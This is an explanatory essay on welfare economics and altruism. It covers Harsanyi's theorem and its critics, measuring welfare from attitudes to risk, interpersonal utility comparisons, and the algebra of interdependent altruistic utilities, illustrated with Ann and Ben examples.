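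Even if we accept all its premises, Harsanyi's theorem supports adding VNM utilities, whereas utilitarians add welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi never showed these to be the same. A person's utility and her welfare may rank all outcomes that involve no risk in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between those outcomes.

Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare, for both Ann and Ben.

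| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The unequal outcome has more total welfare but less total utility. If we weight Ann and Ben equally, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the equal outcome is better, although a utilitarian would have to call it worse. Raising Ann's welfare from 0 to 4 adds 2 to total utility, while raising Ben's from 4 to 9 adds only 1, even though his welfare rises more. The result is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when the person who receives it is worse off.

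The square root also describes an attitude to risk. A coin toss between welfares of 0 and 9 has an average welfare of 4.5, but it is only as good for Ann as a certain welfare of 2.25, because both have an expected utility of 1.5. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important even if it doesn't establish utilitarianism, because it connects the right attitude to risk in one person's life with the right attitude to inequality between people. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if we should be neutral about risks to welfare, and to prioritarianism if we should be cautious about them.

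Harsanyi didn't accept that there was a problem. Sen had written in 1976 that VNM values matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would then be adding up VNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare, in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who quotes both, says Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point. But Harsanyi was right that if his premises are true and the weights are equal, the equal outcome in the table is better whatever we call the numbers. Sen's objection is that this ranking may not be utilitarian.

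The theorem also allows the overall ranking to give Ann's welfare more weight than Ben's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights with a principle of impartiality, according to which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility must then depend on welfare in the same way, apart from a constant that makes no difference to comparisons. But the principle makes sense only if we can compare Ann's level of welfare with Ben's, and we can't make that comparison from their separate rankings of lotteries.

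Harsanyi had a second argument for adding utilities. He imagined a rational observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Such an observer would rank outcomes by the average of everyone's VNM utilities, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed. Sen and Weymark's objection applies here too, because these are still VNM utilities.

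### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi needs utility to be a positive affine transformation of welfare. Broome identifies an assumption that would guarantee this and calls it *Bernoulli's hypothesis*:

one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as high.

If this is true, welfare is itself a VNM utility, and any other VNM utility for the same ranking is a positive affine transformation of welfare. So utility could not be the square root of welfare.

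Broome admits that the hypothesis seems implausible at first. It implies that keeping her present welfare is no better for Ann than a coin toss that either doubles it or reduces it to zero. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. Harsanyi's premises and the principle of impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risks to welfare is right for everyone. If there has to be one such attitude, neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor daring. This is a weak reason, since the middle position need not be the correct one. We could also doubt the premises because they lead to the conclusion that one attitude is right for everyone.

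Broome's main defence is that we can tell that one life is better than another, but may have no clear intuitive idea of *how much* better before we adopt the hypothesis. In that case, we could use the hypothesis to define amounts of welfare. If soup is exactly as good for Ben as a coin toss between curry and nothing, we would say that the step from nothing to soup is as large as the step from soup to curry. Broome compares this to a pair of scales, on which a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two identical apples in the other.

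Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to measure amounts of welfare. Health economists use versions of the first two below. Each assigns 1 to a good outcome and 0 to a neutral one.

| Method | An outcome gets 1/2 if … | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trading off people | two people having it is as good as one person having the good outcome | Welfare adds up across people |
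| Trading off time | two years of it are as good as one year of the good state | Welfare adds up over time |
| Counting noticeable steps | it takes half as many barely noticeable increases in pleasure to reach it as to reach the good outcome | Welfare is pleasure, and all noticeable steps are equal |
| Comparing changes | going from neutral to it is as good as going from it to the good outcome | We can compare changes as well as outcomes |
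| Comparing gambles | it is as good as a coin toss between the good and the neutral outcome | Bernoulli's hypothesis |

Harsanyi couldn't use the first method without assuming what he wanted to prove. The other methods might give different answers about the same life, and we would then have to decide which of them measured welfare.

### Greaves on what "welfare" means

Greaves argues that there may have been no fact about which scale was the right one. Suppose some people are moving cubic boxes through doorways, and one of them asks whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length and no if it means twice the volume. The ordinary way we talk about size doesn't determine which it means. In her view, talk of amounts of welfare was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so utilitarianism didn't have a definite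 meaning.

On this account, Harsanyi gave the word "utility" a more precise meaning and then showed that utilitarianism in this sense, at least in its weighted form, follows from his premises. Greaves therefore calls Sen and Weymark's objection a "semantic storm in a teacup". Before Harsanyi, von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility to temperature, which people could describe only as higher or lower until thermometry gave it a proper scale.

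Greaves also suggests why Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity needs a measurement procedure to have any meaning, while Sen relied on introspection. Greaves thinks neither standard is right. Mass has a meaning even though physicists can't define it by a measurement procedure without using other theoretical terms, such as force. Introspection isn't enough either, because her made-up word "blorg" has no meaning, however sure someone is that they know what it means.

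Greaves decides what "welfare" refers to by asking which scale best fits what people say about it and which is least arbitrary. The VNM scale does well on the first test because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which benefits, whereas a count of barely noticeable pleasures might have little to do with how much a change matters. She calls her conclusion tentative because it depends on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings.

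The way people talk about welfare doesn't always support the VNM scale, though. Ann could say that soup would do her exactly half as much good as curry, but that she would still take the soup over a coin toss between curry and nothing because she hates gambling with her dinner. Her remark seems to make sense, but it would be false by definition if her choices between gambles determined how much good each meal would do her. Such remarks are some evidence that we mean something else by amounts of welfare, even if we don't have an exact scale in mind.

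### Four explanations of one curve

Dietrich sides with Sen and tries to provide what Sen's side lacked, which is a way to measure welfare using only rankings of lotteries.

Suppose that in choices that affect only herself, Ann's VNM utility for money is the square root of the amount. She then finds $25 as good as a coin toss between $4 and $64, because the utility of $25 is 5, which is the average of 2 and 8, the utilities of $4 and $64. A curve like this, which gets flatter as money increases, is called *concave*. Dietrich gives four explanations of such a curve. To illustrate them, let Ann's welfare be 0 with $4 and 10 with $64, so that the toss has an expected welfare of 5 under each explanation.

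| Effect of an extra dollar on Ann's welfare | Ann's welfare with $25 | Ann's attitude to risks to her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The same, however much she has | 3.5 | Averse |
| Smaller, the more she has | 5 | Neutral |
| Slightly smaller, the more she has | 4.2 | Slightly averse |
| Larger, the more she has | 1.5 | Strongly averse |

In the first row, a certain welfare of 3.5 is as good for Ann as a gamble with an average of 5, so she must dislike risking her welfare. In the second row, her rankings of lotteries are fully explained without such a dislike. Those rankings are the same in all four rows. Harsanyi recognised only the second explanation. He thought people were cautious with money only because extra money does them less and less good.

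Dietrich mentions another view, held by Buchak and the economist Peter Wakker, that attitude to risk affects only the weights people give to chances, as in the rule that fitted the Allais choices. The utilities of the prizes could then measure welfare alone. But someone who obeys independence gives every chance its ordinary weight, so this view implies that she is neutral about risks to her welfare. It can't describe someone who obeys the axioms but is cautious about her welfare.

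### A constant attitude to risk

To choose among these explanations, Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risks to her welfare doesn't depend on how well off she is. If a coin toss between welfares of 1 and 2 is as good for Ann as a guaranteed 1.4, then a toss between 2 and 3 must be as good as a guaranteed 2.4.

The same assumption about money would be much less plausible. Owning either nothing or $10,000, with equal chances, might be as good for Ann as owning $2,000 for certain. But owning either $100,000 or $110,000, with equal chances, should be about as good for her as owning the average, $105,000, rather than the $102,000 that the assumption implies, because the outcome would hardly affect her welfare.

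With some technical conditions, the assumption implies that

u = (e^(ρw) − 1) / ρ, or equivalently w = ln(ρu + 1) / ρ,

where u is VNM utility, w is welfare, and ρ is the person's attitude to risks to her welfare. A negative ρ means that she dislikes them and a positive ρ that she likes them. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches w = u, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis. The formula is exponential because adding a fixed amount to every welfare level multiplies e^(ρw) by a fixed number, which doesn't change how lotteries compare. In the example with a certain 1.4, ρ is about −0.82.

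Many values of ρ can still fit the same ranking. Dietrich therefore adds the assumption that a person's welfare could be as high or as low as we like. If Ann dislikes risks to her welfare, her utility gets closer and closer to a ceiling of −1/ρ as her welfare rises, so the height of the ceiling reveals ρ. He sets the zero and the unit of both scales at a reference point such as the poverty line. If the ceiling is 2, then ρ is −0.5, and the formula gives these values:

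| Utility | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

Each step to the right halves the distance to the ceiling and adds 1.39 to Ann's welfare, although each step adds less utility than the last. If her utility had a floor but no ceiling, the method would show that she liked risks to her welfare. If it had neither, the method would show that she was neutral about them. The method doesn't work if utility has both a floor and a ceiling, so we can't apply it to the scale from 0 to 1 that the economist made from Ann's five dinners.

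Dietrich applies his method to a standard model in which a person's caution about risking a given share of her wealth doesn't depend on how rich she is. He finds that her welfare is proportional to the logarithm of her wealth, plus a constant, so each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of welfare. This holds however cautious she is, because the method attributes all differences in caution to ρ.

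The square root belongs to this model, under which Ann's welfare with $25 is now 6.6 on the scale from 0 to 10. A toss with an average welfare of 5 is as good for her as a certain 6.6, so she *likes* risks to her welfare, and none of the four explanations fits her. This result follows from the square root having a minimum but no maximum. Nobody can observe how Ann would rank gambles over almost no money and over unlimited money, so ρ depends on the curve economists use to extend her actual answers.

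The assumption of a constant attitude can also be questioned. Ann's attitude might instead be constant for proportional changes, such as a 10% gain or loss of welfare, and the same rankings would then give a different measure of her welfare. Dietrich prefers his version because he regards caution as a stable character trait, which should make Ann respond the same way to gaining or losing a given amount of welfare wherever she starts. This argument presupposes that it already makes sense to call gains at different levels of welfare equal, which Broome and Greaves doubt.

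### What Harsanyi's theorem then supports

If everyone dislikes risks to their welfare to the same degree, each person's utility is a concave function of her welfare, and adding utilities gives priority to the worse off. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi, a committed utilitarian, was in effect a prioritarian.

Someone who still wants to add welfare has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a planner can give Ann and Ben a welfare of 4 each, or toss a single coin that leaves both at 9 or both at 0. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the certain 4 is better for both, since it has a utility of 2 and the toss has an expected utility of 1.5. But the toss has the higher expected total welfare, 9 against 8. A planner who maximises expected total welfare obeys the axioms, but breaks the Pareto principle by tossing the coin.

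The planner could instead find the certain level of welfare that would be as good for each person as the option, and add up those levels. The toss is worth 2.25 to each person, so it scores 4.5, while the certain option scores 8. This method always respects the Pareto principle, but the planner's ranking of lotteries can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Dietrich proposes a compromise he calls *risk-impartial utilitarianism*. The planner adds up welfare when there is no risk. Under risk, the planner ranks lotteries over total welfare the way a person with society's average ρ would rank lotteries over her own welfare. This ranking obeys the axioms and takes account of people's caution.

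Risk-impartial utilitarianism can still violate the Pareto principle. If Ann and Ben both dislike risks to their welfare, it favours the split toss, where exactly one of them eats, because total welfare varies less than in the joint toss, where both eat or neither does. But the two tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben. People who care about equality favoured the joint toss instead.

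All these sums require comparisons between people. Dietrich's basic method assumes that everyone has the same welfare at the reference point, and that a small improvement there does everyone the same amount of good. He thinks these assumptions may be reasonable for people in extreme need, who all lack the same basic things, but he accepts they are questionable elsewhere.

The measure also doesn't solve the problem of self-sacrifice. If we applied it to the preferences of the mother with two jobs, it would at best measure how strongly she wants each outcome, whether for her own sake or her daughter's. To measure her welfare, we would have to start from judgements about what is better for *her*.

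Ben's utilities can still help Ann if she wants his life to go well. When he is thinking only of himself and choosing between options whose outcomes are certain, his ranking is a reasonable guide to which option would be better for him. In that case, she doesn't need to know his attitude to risk.

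## When one person cares about another, what does she care about?

When Ann gives Ben the last of the curry for his own sake, she might have any of four aims. She might want him to have particular goods, such as a hot meal or good health. She might care about his welfare, meaning how well his life goes. She might want him to get what he prefers, whatever that is. Or she might want his utility function to have a high value. If Ben is hungry and likes curry, all four aims lead her to the same act, so we need cases where they lead to different acts to find out which she has.

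*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) calls altruism *paternalistic* if Ann cares directly about what happens to Ben and ignores his own preferences, and *non-paternalistic* if she takes his preferences into account. If Ann wants Ben to eat vegetables because they are healthy, her altruism is paternalistic in this sense, even if she would never make him eat them. Concern for Ben's welfare can be either, depending on whether Ann uses his preferences to decide what is good for him.

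### Cases where the aims conflict

Suppose Ben's doctor has told him to give up butter, but he doesn't enjoy food without it. If Ann cares only about his health, she will hide the butter. If she cares about his welfare, she has to weigh his pleasure against the risk to his health, and she may well give him the butter.

Now suppose Ben is addicted to painkillers and asks Ann to fetch his pills. Another dose would be bad for his health and, on balance, for his welfare, so she will refuse if she cares about either. If she wants him to have what he prefers, it seems she should fetch them. But that morning, Ben asked her to keep the pills hidden however much he begged. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes milder reversals as common, since people want their future selves to eat well and exercise but choose burgers and television today. Ann can't satisfy both of Ben's preferences,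 so to choose between them she needs some further view, perhaps that calm preferences have more authority than cravings.

False beliefs are easier to deal with. Suppose Ben asks for the curry without knowing that it contains nuts, to which he is allergic. He prefers soup to an allergic reaction, so Ann gives him the outcome he prefers by refusing him the curry. His request conflicts with his welfare, but his preferences among outcomes do not. To see this, though, Ann has to work out what Ben would want if he knew what she knows. That is easy with nuts, but if she also corrected what she takes to be his mistakes about religion or politics, the preferences she ended up with might hardly be his.

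Ann may also be wrong about what Ben wants. In *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, Bell and Keeney (2009) describe Joan and Dan, who are choosing between a Brazilian, a French and a Thai restaurant. Each wants to please the other and guesses that the other would like the French one best, so they go there. Over dinner they discover that both would have preferred the Thai. Asking might not have helped, because Dan could sincerely have said that he wanted to go wherever he thought Joan would be happiest. Joan needed to know his *personal* preferences, which leave out his concern for her.

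"What Ben prefers" can therefore mean what he wants for himself or what he wants overall. Bell and Keeney use only personal preferences. Simon and colleagues think that including everything he cares about better fits the spirit of non-paternalistic altruism, although this is circular if he also cares about Ann.

The two meanings differ most when Ben wants something that will never affect him. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit's preference is satisfied, yet his own life doesn't seem to have gone any better. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, quotes this case along with T. M. Scanlon's example of a desire about the chemical composition of a distant star. If Ben had a wish like Parfit's and Ann secretly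 paid for the stranger's treatment, she would give Ben what he prefers without improving his health or, it seems, his welfare. Theories that define welfare by desire have to deal with such cases, usually by excluding some desires.

One suggestion is that a satisfied preference benefits Ben only if he knows about it. Adler doubts that knowledge is enough, because if Ben's wish was a moral one, learning that it came true need not make him better off. Knowledge may not be necessary either, since a faithful spouse can arguably make Ben's life better even if he never finds out whether she was faithful.

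Adler instead uses a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Something is good *from Ben's point of view* if he cares about it. It is good *for Ben* if it is desirable from the perspective of someone, possibly Ben himself, who cares about him. The stranger's recovery is good from Ben's point of view, but it isn't good for him.

### Should Ann defer to Ben?

One reason for Ann to go by Ben's preferences is that he usually knows more than she does about his tastes and circumstances. She can have this reason even if she cares only about his welfare, because she is using his preferences as evidence of what is good for him. The reason no longer applies when she knows better than he does, as with the nuts.

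Another reason is respect. Suppose Ann has $100 to spend on Ben's birthday. A massage would do him the most good, but he asks her to give the money to flood relief instead. He knows what he is asking for and won't change his mind. If Ann books the massage for his sake, he may well be annoyed, because she has replaced his view of what matters with hers. She probably wouldn't want her friends to treat her wishes this way.

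The complaint is more serious if nothing is good for people independently of what somebody values. Someone who believes in objective facts about welfare can say that Ann is right about what is good for Ben, and then argue about whether she should act on it. Without such facts, we can only compare what Ann wants for Ben with what he wants.

In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz distinguishes respect from *concern*. We have concern for people when we care about how life is treating them, and respect for them when we care about how *we* are treating them and limit our actions accordingly. Someone might never violate another person's rights and yet not care how anyone fares, while someone else might take other people's money without a qualm to feed the poor. Respect might stop Ann from searching Ben's room for pills, but it wouldn't oblige her to buy him more. Respect is therefore a better reason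 for not overriding his choices than for wanting all his preferences satisfied.

Wanting all of a person's preferences satisfied also has unpleasant consequences. Suppose Ben wants an old rival to be in pain, although he will never know whether it happens. Hurting the rival would be cruel, and it is hard to see it as a kindness to Ben. If Ann weighted everyone's preferences by their strength, the rival's wish not to suffer might outweigh Ben's wish, but it would not if enough other people shared Ben's wish. She could ignore malicious preferences, but then she would be judging which preferences deserve to count, and deferring to people was supposed to avoid that judgment.

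Ann can give Ben's preferences a large role without letting them decide everything. Adler gives the example of someone who thinks great literature would benefit a friend more than television comedies, but only if the friend has a taste for literature. On this view, the friend's preferences help determine what is good for him. Adler also allows a caring person to disagree with her friend, for example by putting more weight on his health than he does.

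The LessWrong commenter cares about happiness, freedom and fulfilment, and valuing freedom can also justify deferring to someone's preferences. Someone who values Ben's freedom has a reason to let him have the butter even if he would be happier in the long run without it. So the commenter can care whether Ben gets to live as he chooses without valuing his utility function.

### What is half of Ben's utility?

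The fourth aim was for Ben's utility function to have a high value. If a utility function u represents Ben's preferences, 10u + 3 represents them equally well. Ann could therefore raise the value of his dinner from 0.5 to 8 by switching from u to 10u + 3, but Ben wouldn't notice any difference, and nobody who cares about him wants such a change.

She more plausibly means that she weighs gains in Ben's utility against gains of her own. Suppose that

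u_Ann = x_Ann + ½ × u_Ben,

where x_Ann is her *private payoff*, the part of her utility that doesn't come from caring about others. Take the last of the curry again, which would add 0.3 to Ann's private payoff or 0.2 to Ben's utility on his original scale.

| Ben's scale | Ben's gain from the curry | Half of Ben's gain | Ann's gain from the curry | Who gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Ann |
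| 10u + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | Ben |

Adding 3 to Ben's utility doesn't change Ann's decision, because the 3 is there whoever eats the curry, but multiplying his utility by 10 reverses it. So knowing that Ann weighs Ben's utility at one half doesn't tell us what she will do until we fix a scale for his utility.

We can describe Ann's choice to keep the curry on either scale if we adjust the weight to match. A weight of ½ on the first scale corresponds to 0.05 on the second. We can infer only the product of the weight and Ben's gain from her choices. She might keep the curry because she cares little about Ben, or because she cares a lot but thinks he would hardly enjoy it, and the product can be the same in both cases.

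None of this matters when only Ben is affected. If Ann is ordering for him and must choose between soup and a gamble on curry, both scales give the same answer, so she can follow his preferences without comparing him with anyone. She needs a comparison once someone has to give something up. Simon and colleagues accept that every model of altruism relies on such a comparison, at least implicitly. In their own models, the comparison is within one person's preferences, so it shows what Ann would give up for Ben but not which of them would actually gain more.

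### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest remedy is *range normalisation*, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists several reasons for normalising, one of which is that nobody can then overshadow the others by reporting enormous utilities. This is a good reason when people report their own numbers to a system that adds them up, but it is less relevant to Ann, who wants to know how much the curry matters to Ben. She can learn this from range normalisation only if the gap between best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone.

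The results also depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose nothing, soup and curry have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for Ben. Having curry instead of soup then adds 0.5 for him, and suppose it adds 0.3 for Ann. If she counts both gains equally, she will give him the curry. The restaurant now adds a peanut stew that both of them like less than soup. Ann would still rather eat it than go hungry, so her scale stays the same. Ben is allergic to peanuts, so the stew would be −9 on his old scale. If we rescale his utilities so that the stew is 0 and the curry is 1, soup becomes 0.95 and his gain from the curry shrinks to 0.05. Adding a dish that neither of them would order therefore means that Ann should keep the curry. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Kenneth Arrow pointed out this sensitivity to irrelevant options in 1951. It also describes a proposal by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane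 Zuber to make an extra dollar count equally for everyone at the poverty line. That avoids the problem with the stew, but it assumes that poor people all gain equally from a dollar.

Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we don't seem to have any "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose one. Their unit is a change that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as one more dollar or a shift in the chances of winning a prize. They scale each person's utility so that this change always adds the same amount.

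For example, take lotteries with prizes of $0, $10 and $100. In the middle columns below, the unit is a move from $0 for sure to $100 for sure, which is the same as range normalisation. In the last two columns, the unit is a move from $0 for sure to $10 for sure.

| Prize | Ann, $100 unit | Ben, $100 unit | Ann, $10 unit | Ben, $10 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
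| $100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose Ann can raise either her own prize or Ben's from $10 to $100, and she gives his utility gain half the weight of her own. If each person's utility is measured in units of what going from $0 to $100 is worth to them, Ann would gain 0.5 and Ben 0.8. Half of Ben's gain is 0.4, so she raises her own prize. If the unit is instead what going from $0 to $10 is worth to them, Ann would gain 1 and Ben 4. Half of Ben's gain is now 2, so she raises his prize.

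Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sums and range normalisation differ only in the choice of unit. A third kind of unit leads to multiplying people's utilities, measured from the worst outcome, instead of adding them. For any sufficiently varied group of people who maximise expected utility, these methods and combinations of them are the only ones that use a common unit. They say that choosing among the units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that the numbers measure how people feel. Ann can therefore use their result to narrow her options, but not to determine which one reflects what the money would do for Ben.

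Harsanyi offers another way to find a common scale. He imagines an observer who ranks lives by picturing herself living each one with that person's tastes. These rankings are called *extended preferences*. If the observer finds being Ben with curry exactly as good as a coin toss between being Ann with curry and being Ann with soup, then Ben's life with curry is halfway between the other two on a single scale. To turn this into a measure of welfare for everyone, Harsanyi had to assume that all observers would rank lives the same way, which Adler sees no reason to expect. He also needed Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that the value of a gamble to a person is its expected welfare.

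Adler thinks that Harsanyi's method goes wrong even earlier. Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, can't compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare, because nobody born in the first century BC could have been her. She could pretend to be them, as an actor does, but then she might prefer a drug addict's ruin to an accountant's contentment because it is more dramatic. An observer's preferences may also have nothing to do with welfare. Someone who believes in punishment might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who goes free, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer.

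In Adler's account, Ann cares about Ben instead of imagining being him. To compare two outcomes for Ben, she asks which she would want if she cared only about him. She can't care only about Ben and only about someone else at once, so to compare two people she has to judge directly which of them is better off. To compare the sizes of their gains, as a weight of one half requires, she needs either another direct judgement or, again, Bernoulli's hypothesis. When observers disagree, Adler considers accepting only the comparisons on which they all agree, which could leave many lives unranked.

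This account explains welfare partly through people's judgements about welfare. Adler defends this by comparing it to explaining what it is to be red by how things look to normal observers. But if Ann sets Ben's scale this way, the size of his gain depends partly on her judgement about how his life is going, and not only on his preferences. Her fourth aim has then become a concern for his welfare.

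### Does Ben have a share of Ann's utility?

The commenter also claimed that no part of the total they care about is "an individual's utility". Suppose we have a common scale for welfare, and that Ann's utility depends only on her own welfare, w_1, and Ben's, w_2. Her utility is *additively separable* if we can write it as

u = V_1(w_1) + V_2(w_2),

where V_1 depends only on her welfare and V_2 only on his. V_2(w_2) would then be Ben's share of the total.

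Now suppose Ann dislikes inequality, and her utility is

u = w_1 + w_2 − |w_1 − w_2| / 2.

The last term subtracts half the gap between them. We can see what happens when Ben's welfare rises from 4 to 6.

| Ann's welfare | u if Ben's welfare is 4 | u if Ben's welfare is 6 | Value of Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

The same gain is worth three times as much when Ben is worse off than Ann, because it then narrows the gap between them. If u were additively separable, the gain would be worth V_2(6) − V_2(4) in both rows.

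If u is a VNM utility, this settles the matter, since positive affine transformations can't make the two gains equal. If only the order of the outcomes matters, we can stretch u in other ways, and one of them might turn it into a sum. To rule this out, write each outcome as a pair, with Ann's welfare first. The formula makes (0, 4) exactly as good as (1, 1), since both score 2, and (1, 7) exactly as good as (2, 4), since both score 5. If some sum represented this ranking, then

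V_1(0) + V_2(4) = V_1(1) + V_2(1)

V_1(1) + V_2(7) = V_1(2) + V_2(4).

Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

V_1(0) + V_2(7) = V_1(2) + V_2(1).

So (0, 7) would have to be exactly as good as (2, 1). But the formula gives them 3.5 and 2.5, so no sum can represent Ann's ranking.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the general conditions, which Debreu established in 1960. Preferences are *weakly separable* if the ranking of any two options that differ in only one respect doesn't depend on what they have in common. They are *strongly separable* if this also holds for options that differ in several respects. When at least three things matter to someone and her preferences are complete and transitive, they have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable, though infinite sets of options also require a technical condition.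 When only two things matter, as in Ann's case, the preferences must also satisfy *double cancellation*, which the example violates.

Ann's preferences are at least weakly separable, since she always wants more welfare for Ben if her own stays the same. A stronger dislike of inequality can violate even this condition. In the textbook's example, a woman with three friends prefers all four of them to have equal pleasure. When she and two of the friends are at 2, she would rather the third friend were at 2 than at 8. When she and the same two friends are at 8, she would rather he were at 8. Simon and colleagues would not call this woman's preferences altruistic, because they define an altruist as someone who always welcomes an improvement for one person that makes nobody else worse off.

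Concern for the worse off doesn't have to break separability. If Ann were a prioritarian with the utility √w_1 + √w_2, a gain to Ben would matter more to her when he was badly off, but how much it mattered wouldn't depend on her own welfare. The commenter's claim therefore depends on caring how people's lives compare, as well as how each life goes.

The textbook suggests that when preferences aren't separable, we may have left out something the person basically cares about. So we could try to save the sum by counting equality as a third thing Ann values, alongside her own welfare and Ben's. Ann's utility then has three terms, but while Ben's share is w_2, the term for equality belongs to neither of them. Debreu's theorem also requires that we can vary the three separately, and we can't, because equality changes only when someone's welfare does.

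Even when Ann's utility is a sum, the term for Ben, V_2, describes how much his life matters to her and may not be his own utility. Simon and colleagues identify a condition under which two altruists with additive preferences value each person's outcomes on the same scale. The condition requires that if Ann would give up as much to move Ben from nothing to soup as from soup to curry, Ben would accept the same loss to Ann for either step. If he thinks the first step matters far more, V_2 is Ann's valuation of his dinner, which differs from his own.

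## What happens when two people's utilities depend on each other?

In the earlier example, Ann gave half weight to Ben's utility, while Ben cared only about his own dinner. If Ben also gives weight to Ann's utility, each person's utility depends on the other's, which is the self-reference that worried the LessWrong commenter. Algebra removes most of the difficulty, as long as people don't give each other's utility too much weight.

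### Solving for both utilities at once

For a given dinner, let u_A and u_B be Ann's and Ben's utilities, and let x_A and x_B be their private payoffs, which leave out their concern for each other. Let a be the weight Ann gives to Ben's utility, and b the weight he gives to hers. We can call these weights *care coefficients*. They have a meaning only once we have fixed a scale for each person's utility, so suppose we have done that. Then

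u_A = x_A + a × u_B

u_B = x_B + b × u_A.

Equations like these form an *interdependent utility system*. To solve it, we replace u_B in Ann's equation with the right-hand side of Ben's:

u_A = x_A + a × x_B + ab × u_A.

Subtracting ab × u_A from both sides and dividing by 1 − ab gives Ann's utility, and the same steps give Ben's:

u_A = (x_A + a × x_B) / (1 − ab)

u_B = (x_B + b × x_A) / (1 − ab).

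Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the dinner gives Ann a private payoff of 6 and Ben a private payoff of 3. Then u_A is 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 and u_B is 6 / 0.75 = 8. These values satisfy the original equations, since 10 is 6 plus half of 8, and 8 is 3 plus half of 10. The self-reference is no worse than in a school puzzle where Ann has $6 plus half as much money as Ben, and Ben has $3 plus half as much as Ann.

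We can also find the answer by repeated substitution. We start by setting each person's utility equal to their private payoff, then repeatedly recalculate each person's utility using the other's latest number.

| Round | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 9.996 | 7.995 |

The calculation never ends, but the numbers get as close as we like to 10 and 8. Every two rounds, Ann's concern travels to Ben and back, and the remaining distance shrinks to a quarter of what it was, because ab is 0.25. Adding up all these echoes gives

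u_A = (x_A + a × x_B) × (1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …).

When ab is between −1 and 1, the series in brackets adds up to 1 / (1 − ab), so both methods give the same result.

Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, defines people's utilities as the values that repeated substitution converges to. He describes the starting values as the utilities of "thoughtless players", who haven't yet noticed anyone else. He also explains why Ann's equation has to start from her private payoff rather than her own utility. If her utility were the average of itself and Ben's, it would have to equal Ben's, whatever her private payoff was.

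Simon and colleagues prefer to solve the equations directly, which they compare to finding a game's equilibrium without following an endless sequence of responses. They also make each person's weights add up to 1, so that Ann's utility is a weighted average of her private payoff and Ben's utility. With equal weights, Ann's and Ben's utilities become 5 and 4, half the earlier numbers, and represent the same preferences.

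The averages fail to determine the two utilities only if neither person gives any weight to their own payoff. Ann's and Ben's utilities must then be equal, but they could equal any number. If Joan and Dan, the couple choosing a restaurant, each wanted only what the other wanted, neither would have a reason to pick one restaurant over another.

### How the equations can fail

Other systems fail in more interesting ways, and *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects three examples from earlier work by economists.

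If two people's utilities depend on each other, the equations that define them may have no solution. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 plus Ben's, and Ben's is 1 plus Ann's. Each utility would have to be larger than the other, which is impossible. Repeatedly substituting each value into the other person's equation would raise both utilities by 1 every round, without end. The example comes from a 1983 paper by David Pearce.

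Another system has two solutions. Suppose that, for a particular dinner, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both equations hold if the utilities are both 0 or both 1. Ray and Vohra, who take this example from a 2018 paper by Vásquez and Weretka, say it describes two people who love each other and could both be happy or both be unhappy. A complete description of who ate what therefore doesn't determine how good the dinner was for either of them, so we can't tell from these equations alone whether Ann prefers this dinner to another one.

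Repeated substitution favours the solution in which both utilities are 1. If both start at 0.01, they become 0.1, then about 0.32 and 0.56, and they approach 1. They stay at 0 only if both start there. So if the equations described moods that respond to each other, the unhappy state would be fragile, because a slight improvement in both people's moods would grow.

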